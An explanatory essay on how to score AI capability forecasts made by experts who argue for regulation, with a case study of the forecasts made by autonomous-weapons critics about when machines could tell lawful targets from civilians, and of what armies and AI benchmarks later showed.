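# How reliable are AI capability forecasts made by experts who argue for regulation?

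## What is being judged, and how can a dated claim be scored?

An AI capability forecast is a statement about when a machine will, or will not, be able to do some task. Companies and investors use such forecasts to plan. Legislators use them too, because a law can take years to pass and the technology keeps changing in the meantime. When they vote on whether to restrict a kind of machine, they need to estimate what it will do several years from now. They usually get that estimate from experts, some of whom are also asking for a particular law.

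The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this difficulty the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act on thin evidence, they may pass useless or harmful rules, but waiting may leave society exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier version with a stronger warning that, if capabilities jump suddenly, it may be too late to do anything. Researchers disagree about how to respond. Some want a high standard of evidence before governments commit to strong measures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) counters that delaying transparency rules for lack of evidence makes the missing evidence harder to collect. Both camps rely on forecasts in place of observations that nobody can make yet, so the forecaster's reliability matters a great deal.

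### Who makes the forecasts

An advocacy setting is any occasion when an expert gives a forecast to support a policy request, such as testimony, an open letter, a campaign report or a submission to government. The experts come from universities, campaign groups and the AI companies themselves. According to Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), 21 people gave about 15 hours of testimony at six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, and technology companies were the best represented. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified, as did Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had both signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all calling for more government oversight, according to ABC News' *Tech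 CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

Written submissions come from a wider range of people and organisations. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and businesses were the largest group. They borrow a distinction from science policy between an issue advocate, whose evidence narrows the choice towards one policy, and an honest broker, whose evidence widens it. At equal length, a comment from a university or a civil society organisation cited more than twice as many sources as one from a business, but a well-documented forecast can still be wrong. More than half of the commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once.

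Some of these people have money at stake. Economic incentives may bias the evidence that companies collect about their own systems, according to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). It is less clear whether such incentives lead people to exaggerate their forecasts or play them down. A chief executive who tells a legislature that the company's product will soon be dangerous also signals to investors that it will soon be powerful, and a licensing rule may hurt a small rival more than the company. But a frightening forecast may also lead to rules that reduce the company's sales. Academics and campaigners usually have less money at stake, though their grants, donations and reputations can depend on a problem seeming urgent.

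### Two arguments that need opposite forecasts

Experts ask for regulation on two different grounds. The too-capable argument is that machines will soon be able to do something dangerous, so the law should be in place before then. The not-capable-enough argument is that people will use machines for tasks the machines cannot do well enough. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) state the second argument plainly in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*: deployed AI systems often do not work, and policymakers tend to skip asking whether a system functions at all. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) extends this to "Impossible AI", meaning systems sold for tasks they cannot perform, and warns advocates against "criti-hype", criticism that takes a maker's boasts at face value and so helps to spread them.

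If wanting a law biases an expert's estimate, the bias should run in opposite directions for the two arguments. Experts who make the too-capable argument should give dates earlier than machines actually reach the threshold, and experts who make the not-capable-enough argument should give dates later than machines reach it. A general misjudgement of how fast AI progresses would push both groups' dates in the same direction, so comparing the groups helps distinguish it from the effect of advocacy. But even a clear gap between them would not show whether experts shade their dates to support a law or support the law because of an honest belief about the date.

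### From a sentence to a verdict

A dated claim is a recorded statement that machines will, may or will not reach a capability threshold within a stated period. A capability threshold is a level of performance that a machine either has or has not reached. Before looking at what happened, the grader writes down the claim's exact wording, the date the expert made it, the threshold, the period and the probability, if the expert gave one. The question-writing instructions in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a paper on forecasting with language models, similarly require exact conditions for judging the outcome, a date, and a source that will settle it.

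The claim then receives one of five verdicts.

- **Right**: events matched the claim within its period.
- **Too early**: the period ended before machines reached the threshold. If they still have not reached it, the size of the error is unknown.
- **Too late**: machines reached the threshold sooner than the expert said they would. "No machine will do this before 2030" is too late if a machine does it in 2028.
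- **Still open**: the period is still running and nothing has settled the claim.
- **Unscorable**: no evidence could settle it, usually because the expert named no threshold or no period.

Graders still have a lot of freedom. The State of AI Report, an investor's annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if each partial hit counts as half. One way to limit that freedom is to state in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, as *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a 2026 forum post, does when grading a well-known essay's predictions.

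### One forecast, four readings

Most of the difficulty in scoring a dated claim comes from deciding what threshold it must meet, as a fictional example shows. In June 2020 a professor asks a parliamentary committee to restrict lock-picking robots, saying that within five years machines will be able to open the front door of an ordinary house. In 2023 a university robot opens a common lock clamped to a laboratory bench, after forty tries. In 2024 a burglar gets into one house with a home-made device. In March 2026 a fire brigade acquires a robot that opens nine doors out of ten, and at the end of that year only a handful of brigades own one.

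A second witness at the same hearing has the opposite worry, because fire brigades are planning to replace locksmiths with robots. This witness tells the committee that no machine will be able to open an ordinary front door within five years.

| Reading of "able to open a front door" | When it happens | "Machines will, by June 2025" | "Machines will not, by June 2025" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | 2023 | Right | Too late |
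| Reliable field use | March 2026 | Too early | Right |
| Wide deployment | Not by December 2026 | Too early | Right |
| Actual harm (a burglary) | 2024 | Right | Too late |

The device can do harm here before it is reliable, because a burglar needs it to work only once. The table also shows how a grader could unintentionally bias the results. A grader who accepts laboratory demonstrations will find the first witness accurate and the second too pessimistic about machines, while one who requires reliable field use will find the second accurate and the first too optimistic.

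In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three stages: when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be correct, since they are predicting different stages. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues also argue that the stage to watch depends on the policy, with safety measures tied to the capability itself, since a dangerous one can matter before many people have it, while labour policy can wait for economic effects.

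By the same principle, when an expert left the threshold vague, it is fair for the grader to use the reading that the policy request needs. One successful break-in is enough to support a law against burglars' tools, while a fire brigade should be judged by its failure rate. Both witnesses were right under this rule.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Claims can be scored more precisely when experts attach probabilities to them. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the events they call 80% likely will happen.

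The Brier score measures the error of a forecast as (*f* − *y*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If an event does not happen, an expert who gave it 80% scores 0.8², or 0.64, and an expert who gave it 20% scores 0.2², or 0.04. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every claim. The grader averages the scores over many claims.

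Exaggerating worsens an expert's expected Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose an expert privately believes that a machine has a 30% chance of reaching some threshold, but tells a committee 80% to get its attention. If the private belief is sound, the expected score for saying 80% is 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.64, or 0.46. Saying 30% would have given 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. Every other forecast has a worse expected score than the honest one, and statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. In advocacy, however, experts aren't rewarded for their Brier scores, and the reward for alarming the committee comes years before the forecast is scored.

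Calibration alone is a weak test. If three of ten thresholds are reached by their forecast dates, a forecaster who gave each a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the three from the other seven. That forecaster's average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. A forecaster who gave 90% to the three and 10% to the rest would score 0.01.

The small number of forecasts is a worse problem, because few advocates have made ten with stated probabilities. One failed forecast at 80% doesn't show that the forecaster was wrong to say 80%, since one in five such forecasts should fail. Even over ten independent forecasts at 80%, a perfectly calibrated expert will get six or fewer right about 12% of the time.

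### "Could" and "substantial risk"

*Words or Numbers?* (2025) reviews research finding that forecasters tend to prefer words to numbers, and that vague words help them keep their credibility after a mistake. A grader can try to convert the words to probabilities, but this helps little when the probabilities are close to 50%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) includes a table, pooled from studies of human readers, in which "could be" corresponds to a probability of 0.47 and "may" to about 0.50. An expert whose "could" counts as 47% scores 0.28 if the event happens and 0.22 if it does not, close to the 0.25 that a 50% forecast scores either way.

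Averages also hide how much readers differ. The intelligence analyst Sherman Kent surveyed 23 intelligence officers about the probability words in their own reports and found that they attached different numbers to the same words, as *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) recounts. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) reports especially large disagreement about phrases that express probabilities between 20% and 80%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a synthesis of 20 studies that found broad agreement on most of the 52 expressions it covered, with "possible" as the notable exception. "Could" usually means little more than "possible". It therefore seems reasonable to score "likely" with some caution and to mark a bare "could" as unscorable.

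"Substantial risk" also mixes how probable an event is with how bad it would be. An expert who puts a catastrophe at 5% can honestly call that substantial, but a listener may infer a much higher probability. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarises experiments in which people took the same expression to mean a greater likelihood when the consequences were more severe, even after researchers had controlled for how common the events were. If the catastrophe never happens, that is only weak evidence against a 5% forecast, and the expert never stated the higher figure.

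### Warnings that come with a condition

Many warnings are explicitly or implicitly conditional on the government not acting. If the government does act, nobody can observe whether the predicted outcome would have happened otherwise. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, work through a stylised case from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing always works. A forecast of 90% then prevents the wave and a forecast of 10% lets it happen, so any probability the forecaster gives will be wrong.

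As a remedy, Boeken and colleagues propose asking for a forecast under each policy. The forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct and stays correct however officials respond to it. But only the second half can be tested, because officials will choose distancing. Similarly, the AI warning "without safeguards, machines will do X by 2028" can't be scored if the safeguards arrive in 2026 and could have prevented X.

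A public forecast can influence the outcome and still be calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that this was proved after the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because they can negate themselves. Whether a forecast can remain accurate once announced depends partly on how abruptly people respond to it. Suppose the chance of some harm is 90% if experts say nothing, and falls by eight percentage points for every ten points of probability they announce. Experts who announce 50% are then exactly right, because their announcement lowers the chance by 40 points, from 90% to 50%.

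When a warning doesn't come true, outsiders can't easily tell whether it was wrong or whether it led people to prevent the outcome. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) examines this ambiguity in prediction markets. If a market puts 85% on an outcome that then fails to occur, the market may have been wrong, or the price may have prompted the other side to act. Any failed warning could be excused this way, so a grader can ask for a chain of events in which an identifiable body took the warning seriously, did something it would not otherwise have done, and plausibly kept machines below the threshold as a result. Without that chain, the claim counts as too early.

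Forecasts of capability suffer less from this problem than forecasts of harm. A ban on selling lock-picking robots may well prevent burglaries, but a robot in a university laboratory could still open the lock. An expert who warns that a capability is close may also speed up its development. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the whole industry planned around.

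### Thresholds that move and predictions that people remember

People can change the threshold for a forecast after it is made. MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when the language model GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, Sarma and colleagues report, and models' scores were soon so close together near the top that the test could barely distinguish them. Someone who had predicted in 2020 that machines would approach expert scores on MMLU within three years would have been right, but would still have had trouble persuading anyone that machines had approached experts. A sceptic can raise the threshold once a machine meets it, and an advocate whose date has passed can say that the real danger was always the next system. A grader can guard against both by holding the expert to the threshold as it stood on the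 day of the claim.

The last obstacle is the choice of claims. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, analysed five famous cases in depth. This is a good way to study reasoning, but it is poorly suited to estimating an error rate because people remember predictions that came strikingly true, failed badly, or are still useful in an argument. Larger collections help but have their own problems. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, had used a database of 95 predictions, and their finding that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts became widely known. Grace showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that this finding rests on a spreadsheet error, which Armstrong and Sotala accept. Sarma and colleagues repeated the finding ten years after the correction.

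A sounder way to sample claims is to choose an occasion and collect every dated claim from every speaker before checking any outcomes. A grader could do this with all 15 hours of the Senate testimony that Leach studied. The State of AI Report does something similar when it grades each year's whole list of predictions, although its writers choose the questions and grade their own work. Even in a complete list, some claims can't be scored, and some experts make more of these than others. An expert who always says "could" will have no recorded errors, and so may look more accurate than one who gives testable forecasts such as "70% by 2027". Graders should therefore report the number of unscorable claims alongside the hits and misses.

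## When did critics of autonomous weapons say machines could pick out lawful targets, and what happened?

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Scientists and campaigners have been asking governments to ban these weapons since the late 2000s, and much of their case concerns what a machine can recognize on a battlefield. Two rules in the law of war matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and from wounded or surrendering soldiers. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage.

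In arguing for regulation, the campaigners warned that armies would soon have autonomous weapons and also said that these weapons could not tell a soldier from a civilian. Both claims can be true, since an army can field a weapon that identifies targets badly. But they need separate scores, one for when the weapons arrive and one for when they can pick out lawful targets.

### Sharkey's forecasts, 2007 to 2012

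Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, was one of the first scientists to warn about autonomous weapons. According to Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), he became aware of the problem in early 2007 and then spent six months reading US Air Force plans. In August 2009 he said that armed autonomous robots were coming next, that robots "do not have the necessary discriminatory ability", and that no software could make a robot proportional. He thought the danger came from people giving "dumb" machines the capacity to kill.

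His remark about discrimination described the machines of 2009, and he was very probably right about them. But he gave no dates for when the weakness might end, which a legislator would also have wanted to know.

Sharkey gave his fullest answer three years later in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), where he called for a ban on robots that choose their own human targets. He said they lacked three things. The first was adequate sensing, because cameras, infrared sensors and lasers might show that something was a human being, but not much else. The second was a usable definition of a civilian. A computer needs a procedure that is spelled out in full, and the law doesn't supply one. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. The third was common sense and an awareness of what was happening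 around them, which even robots with good sensors would lack.

Sharkey gave a timeframe only for limited visual discrimination, which he thought machines might acquire in narrow circumstances "within the next fifty years". He suspected that human-level discrimination "may be computationally intractable", meaning the calculations could be too large for any practical computer. He offered no proof, and he conceded in a footnote that some "black swan event" could change his mind.

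Sharkey's sentence is hard to score because it contains "may", "some" and "limited". Under the rule for a bare "could", a grader would have to mark it unscorable. But he wouldn't have written "fifty years" about something he expected in five, so the phrase suggests roughly what pace he had in mind.

Progress was much faster. In the autumn of 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto cut the error rate in ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs, from about 26% to about 15%. By the end of 2015 the best program made fewer errors than a person who had practised the task. Sharkey had already given a reason for caution about such results, noting that in 2012 laboratory systems could recognise still faces, but British teenagers were defeating surveillance cameras by putting their hoods up.

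### Human Rights Watch gives a date

In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic cited other people's estimates of when the weapons themselves could be developed. They wrote that "some" military and robotics experts had predicted fully autonomous weapons could be developed within 20 to 30 years. In the press release for the report, Human Rights Watch gave the same range but stated the claim more strongly, writing that "many" experts predicted this and that some expected it even sooner.

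Human Rights Watch could easily have opened with a more alarming date, since it cited military documents with earlier ones. The UK Ministry of Defence had estimated that fully autonomous swarms could be available in 2025. A US roadmap for ground robots predicted "full-autonomy packages" for their payloads by 2020, and the US Air Force thought that by 2030 humans would be the weakest component in a wide array of systems. Human Rights Watch didn't open with any of these dates, which suggests it wasn't simply looking for the most alarming one.

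Human Rights Watch gave no date for when machines could pick out lawful targets, because it regarded the obstacle as permanent. It argued that telling a frightened civilian from an attacker requires understanding intentions, which a machine without emotions can't do. Its example is a mother whose two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier. She runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A human soldier can recognise her fear and hold fire, but a robot might register one person running towards it and two people with weapons.

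Sharkey did the technical review of the Human Rights Watch report, and the organisation also interviewed him for it and quoted him on both distinction and proportionality. Two documents from 2012 therefore rest partly on his judgement, and the report should not count as a second opinion alongside his.

Human Rights Watch also saw a strong likelihood that advanced militaries would field autonomous weapons before the robotics industry knew whether it could build humanlike AI. This prediction connects the campaign's two arguments and is a better forecast than the 20-to-30-year estimate that attracted more attention.

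### Arkin's opposite forecast

The best-known optimist was Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who did research for the US Army. Sharkey quotes him as "convinced" that robots could behave more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers can. Arkin argued that robots wouldn't act out of fear or anger, or shoot first to protect themselves.

Arkin also proposed a design called the "ethical governor", which Human Rights Watch describes in two steps. First, the robot checks whether a possible attack would break any of a list of prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking noncombatants, and whether its orders require the attack. Second, if the attack is both permitted and required, the robot estimates the chance of military success and the likely damage to civilians, and fires only if an algorithm calculates that the balance is acceptable.

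The governor's weak point is its input, because it can apply a rule against shooting civilians only after another system has identified them. Sharkey objected that Arkin left this to sensing systems that others had yet to develop, and that the governor could not tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. Arkin accepted that it was too early to know whether a robot could comply effectively, and he set no date in the passages his critics quote. Both men were sure of the general direction, but neither said what result by what year would prove him wrong, so neither Arkin's forecast nor Sharkey's remark about intractability can be scored.

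### "Within years, not decades"

By 2014 diplomats were discussing the subject at the United Nations. Sharkey wrote a short paper, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems aka "killer robots"*, as chair of a campaigning group of scientists. In it he listed three expert meetings from that year, held at the International Committee of the Red Cross, at the think tank Chatham House, and under the UN convention on conventional weapons. He reported their consensus that distinction was "not viable for the foreseeable future", although machines would gradually improve.

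The claim can't be scored because "the foreseeable future" has no end date. The account of the consensus also comes from one participant, who was campaigning for a ban. At least one prominent lawyer, Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College, had already taken a different position in a 2012 reply to Human Rights Watch.

The next forecast came in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), in which AI and robotics researchers wrote that deploying autonomous weapons would be feasible, practically if not legally, "within years, not decades". Their example makes the claim easier to test. It was armed quadcopters (small drones with four rotors) that search for and kill people who meet pre-defined criteria. They also predicted that such weapons would become cheap and reach the black market, but did not say when.

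The signatories feared that murderers would find the machines useful for assassinations or for killing members of one ethnic group. They didn't say that the machines would obey the law. Their fear seems to conflict with the claim that machines can't tell people apart, since a drone that can pick out an ethnic group might also be able to pick out an army. The two positions are compatible only because a warlord can tolerate a far higher error rate than a lawful commander can.

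Three researchers who opposed the letter at least partly overlooked that difference. In *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018) called near-term feasibility "far from obvious" and thought that unsolved problems might delay the feared weapons "perhaps indefinitely". They asked how a machine would recognise enemies who wear no uniform. If people can't tell child soldiers from children playing at war in photographs, nobody can label those photographs to train a machine, so it can't learn the distinction from them.

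That is a good argument about whether machines can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, but it is weak evidence about when autonomous weapons will arrive, because people can use a weapon whether or not it meets the requirements of the law of war. Ganascia and colleagues even remark that people who fight dirty wars may not care much about precision, which undercuts their own reason for expecting a delay.

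### What armies fielded

Whether these forecasts came true depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. By the broadest definition, such weapons existed before any of the forecasts. The US Navy first installed the Phalanx, a gun that detects and shoots at incoming missiles, on a ship in 1980. Israel's Harpy flies to an area, searches for radar signals, checks them against a database and dives onto any radar that isn't friendly. Human Rights Watch classed defensive guns like the Phalanx as "automatic" and treated the Harpy as a precursor. The fair test of the 2015 letter is its own example, a small flying machine that finds and attacks people, because under the broad definition the letter would have predicted something that already existed.

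The most famous evidence comes from Libya. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating fighters in 2020 with drones and other weapons, including the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a "fire, forget and find" capability. But it didn't document any deaths in an attack in which the machine chose the target, and it didn't make clear which weapons had hit which convoys. The manufacturer said a human operator had to approve each attack. The report is decent evidence that someone had taken such a weapon to war by 2020, but it is poor evidence of what the weapon did there.

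There is much more evidence from Ukraine, but most of it concerns weapons with less autonomy. Both sides have fitted cheap attack drones with machine vision. A pilot still picks the target on a screen, then the software locks onto it and the drone completes its flight even if jamming cuts the radio link. In October 2023 the magazine *New Scientist* reported a Ukrainian company's claim that its Saker Scout drone had found and attacked vehicles with no human operator, on a small scale. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a legal defence of autonomous weapons, also describes broad use of increasingly autonomous systems in the war, and says the vast majority of autonomous weapons now in use or development are for destroying equipment, such as tanks, aircraft and missiles.

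Based on that evidence, the scores below count the weapons as having arrived, in the sense of being "technically feasible and taken to war". Whether they have been widely used against people is left undecided.

| Forecast | When the weapons arrive | When they can pick out lawful targets |
|---|---|---|
| Sharkey, 2012 | "Soon": right, though vague | Limited visual discrimination by 2062: came decades before the limit. Human-level discrimination: unscorable |
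| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Within 20 to 30 years: right as an outer limit, too late as a best guess | Never: still open |
| Sharkey on the 2014 meetings | None given | Not in the foreseeable future: unscorable |
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2015 | Within years, not decades: right | None given |
| Ganascia and colleagues, 2018 | Far from obvious, perhaps delayed indefinitely: too late | Perhaps never: still open |

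Among the campaigners, Human Rights Watch chose a range that now looks late, and Sharkey's fifty years for narrow visual discrimination looks later still. Someone exaggerating to get a ban would be expected to give dates that are too early, so these errors suggest that the campaigners underestimated the technology in general. This is a small set of claims, however, and the most accurate date also came from campaigners, in the 2015 letter. Ganascia and colleagues, who argued against the ban, expected the longest delay.

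### A tank, a person, a uniform and a surrender

"Picking out lawful targets" covers tasks that vary widely in difficulty. Recognising a tank is among the easiest, because tanks have distinctive shapes, engine sounds and radar returns, and a weapon can combine several kinds of sensor. Wood describes distinction for anti-tank weapons as mostly object recognition, but accepts that some of them may attack construction or farm machinery by mistake. Recognising an object correctly also doesn't make it lawful to attack. Sharkey points out that the Harpy can identify a radar but can't distinguish one on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

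Detecting a person is also fairly easy. The SGR-1, a sentry gun that South Korea installed for testing on its northern border in 2010, had heat and motion sensors that could detect people two miles away by day and one mile by night, according to Human Rights Watch. This is useful for a sentry, but it does almost nothing to distinguish combatants from civilians, because civilians also give off heat and move.

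A uniform makes a target easier to identify, and Wood says that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform about as well as a soldier could, citing a 2016 think-tank report and a 2020 law article by Elliot Winter. Those sources reasonably support the view that the task is feasible, but they don't measure how often a drone correctly identifies a uniform that is muddy, partly hidden or similar to its own side's.

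The law requires a soldier who wants to surrender to express it clearly, for instance by laying down arms and raising both hands, or by showing a white flag, so the attacker doesn't have to infer the intention. That answers part of the argument in *Losing Humanity*, which treats understanding intentions as essential. Wood says that some existing weapons can already recognise these gestures reliably, but the support consists of claims about South Korean sentry guns in a news feature and a commentary from 2015. A fixed gun covering an empty border strip is about the easiest case for recognising surrender. A drone diving at a trench may have the soldier in view for only a few seconds, from above and through smoke.

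The wounded are harder to recognise, because a wounded soldier is protected only if unable to fight. Wood argues that the law requires less of attackers who have less information. For example, the pilot of a fast jet can't look and listen as an infantryman clearing a trench can, so the law doesn't require it. But Wood says an army can't lighten its duties by buying drones with poor sensors, because poor sensors never excuse an unlawful attack and a commander may use such drones in fewer places.

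In many wars of the past few decades, fighters have worn no uniform. Sharkey, in a later interview with Tatyana Kanunnikova, said that telling civilians from fighters is "not just a visual task but relies on context". Human soldiers struggle with it too. Attackers must by law treat a person as a civilian in cases of doubt, so Wood suggests that machines hold fire until somebody uses a weapon against friendly troops or protected people. A machine following this rule would spare a lookout, or a man directing mortar fire by telephone, even when the law allows an attack on them. Its errors would mostly spare fighters rather than harm civilians, provided it can recognise a weapon and see where it is pointing.

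No army or manufacturer appears to have published field error rates for any of these tasks. A useful error rate would give the share of observed civilians that a system labelled as combatants in stated conditions, alongside the same rate for soldiers doing the same job. Reports that a guided drone hits its target more often show that it reached the object somebody had chosen, but not whether the choice was lawful. Without such error rates, nobody can show whether the distinction threshold has been met or is out of reach.

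### Sharkey's three gaps in 2026

Tests of general AI models offer a rough substitute. They don't involve battlefields, but they do measure the abilities that Sharkey said were missing.

His second gap, the missing definition of a civilian, has changed the most. Sharkey assumed that a programmer would have to write the definition down. In machine learning, developers instead show a system many labelled examples and it learns the pattern, much as people learn to recognise a chair without being able to define one. A modern language model can also read the 1977 protocol and apply it to a case described in words. Sharkey was right that the law contains no codable definition, but the lack of one is no longer the obstacle he thought it was. The problem that Ganascia and colleagues raised remains. Somebody has to label the examples, and a person looking at drone footage often doesn't know who was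 a civilian.

For sensing, the most useful evidence is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, or sixteen out of sixteen. For the same five models, the average fell to 85.8%.

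The stricter score is closer to the standard a weapon needs to meet, because a drone that recognises a civilian from one angle but not another will eventually kill someone as a result.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the wrong answers. Part of the reason is that 58% of the questions included an image, but those questions also went wrong at nearly twice the rate of the others, if not more. Extra time to reason also helped models much less with images than with text.

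The test is limited as evidence about weapons in several ways. Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already failed, so its error rates will be higher than on an ordinary sample of easy questions. Individual human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' score on a single try, though the models also answered the variants. Nobody gave people the sixteen-answer version. A rater with that accuracy who made mistakes at random would pass it only about 21% of the time, although real people's mistakes aren't random. The results therefore support the claim that models see less dependably than they reason, but not the claim that people are more dependable than models. A second test from the same month, *HumanSightBench* (2026), does point to consistent weaknesses in models on 2,876 visual questions chosen for being easy for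 people.

Sharkey expected machines' vision to improve first and doubted that they would ever have common sense. In written tasks, the order looks more like the reverse. *Humanity's First Exam* can't establish that common sense came before dependable vision, because only 16 of its 544 questions concern common sense and the physical world.

Another test strongly suggests the opposite. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), people and models answer questions about things a picture implies but doesn't directly show, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. People passed 93.1% of the test. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 53.6%, even at its maximum reasoning effort.

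One of the test's questions comes very close to distinction. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), the announcement by Elorian, one of the companies behind the test, includes a photograph of a light aircraft in a hangar with several people around it. The models had to say whether the people were visitors or crew preparing the aircraft. The open access panels show that they are crew, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered "visitors" on all three attempts. In a war, the same error would mean mistaking people servicing a military aircraft for people who had come to look at it.

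It isn't clear which of the gaps Sharkey identified caused this mistake. The models may have failed to detect the panels, or they may have detected them but drawn no conclusion. Either way, making that distinction requires working out people's roles from a scene, which models that reason well in text still do badly. Sharkey's doubts about common sense have held up better here than his doubts about narrow visual recognition. The score of 53.6% shows that the best model of October 2026 was still far from solving the problem, but it doesn't support his stronger suspicion that the problem is intractable.

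All of these tests used large general models and mostly clear pictures. A small drone has to carry its own computer, and the people it targets may try to fool it. But a military developer can train a system for one narrow job, such as recognising a particular army's vehicles, and that system may do the job better than any general model. The tests measure broad judgement about scenes, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of a specialised weapon.

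### Is proportionality a capability at all?

Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to limit the damage once somebody has decided to attack, by choosing the right weapon and aiming it well. Software already helped with this in 2012, when the US military was using a program called "bugsplat". Sharkey illustrated its limits with a strike near a school with 200 children, where good software might mean that 50 of them die when another bomb would have killed them all. The hard problem is to decide whether to attack at all, given the lives at risk and the expected military advantage.

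He called the hard decision "qualitative and subjective" and said that responsible, accountable human commanders must make it. This combines two claims. One is that machines can't weigh civilian lives against military advantage as well as a good commander, which is a claim about capability that evidence could support or weaken. Human Rights Watch explains that international courts and armed forces ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available. Researchers could therefore give the same past cases to experienced commanders and to a machine. If the commanders mostly agreed with one another and the machine mostly agreed with them, that would be evidence against the claim. If the commanders disagreed widely, there would be no clear standard for judging the machine.

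The other claim is that a human should make the decision, however well a machine might make it. No test result can refute this, because it concerns responsibility and respect. Somebody has to answer for the deaths, and a machine can't be punished or feel the weight of what it has done. In the interview with Kanunnikova, Sharkey said handing decisions about life and death to machines is an affront to human dignity. A person can hold that view and also believe that machines will soon be better than commanders at the calculation.

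Campaigners often move from one claim to the other without saying so. *Losing Humanity* first disputes that a robot could reason well enough about proportionality, then adds that even a robot that reasoned well enough would be unable to understand people or show mercy. This second argument means that no improvement in machines could change the conclusion. It may well be a sound reason for a ban, but it is not a forecast, so a grader should leave it out of the campaigners' record whether machines fail or improve.

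### Whether the law judges the weapon or the attacker

Lawyers also disagree about whether a machine needs to meet the distinction threshold. Wood argues that critics have misread the rule, which binds the people who attack rather than their weapons. Commanders may lawfully drop bombs, even though a bomb can't tell a soldier from a civilian. On this view, a particular use of an autonomous weapon is lawful if it is acceptable given the weapon's known weaknesses. An unsophisticated weapon might be lawful to use against a column of tanks in a desert but not in a town.

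Wood illustrates this with an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians usually work inside. The commander can destroy the building with a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone in it, or send in an armed drone that recognises combat dress. The drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, and Wood supposes it will kill three to five civilians. Because attackers must minimise civilian harm, Wood concludes the commander would have to use the drone if the attack goes ahead.

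Critics reply that the bomb kills civilians who happen to be near its target, while the drone picks out a cleaner and shoots. Wood answers that the drone carries out a process the commander started, rather than making decisions as an agent, and that the commander aimed at the headquarters in both cases. Some scholars, and by Wood's account the International Criminal Court, would treat even the bombing as a breach of distinction, because the commander knows that destroying the building means killing the civilians inside. Others argue that weapons that keep learning are too unpredictable for anyone to direct responsibly. Wood sets that objection aside as applying to a narrower class of machines than the ones under discussion.

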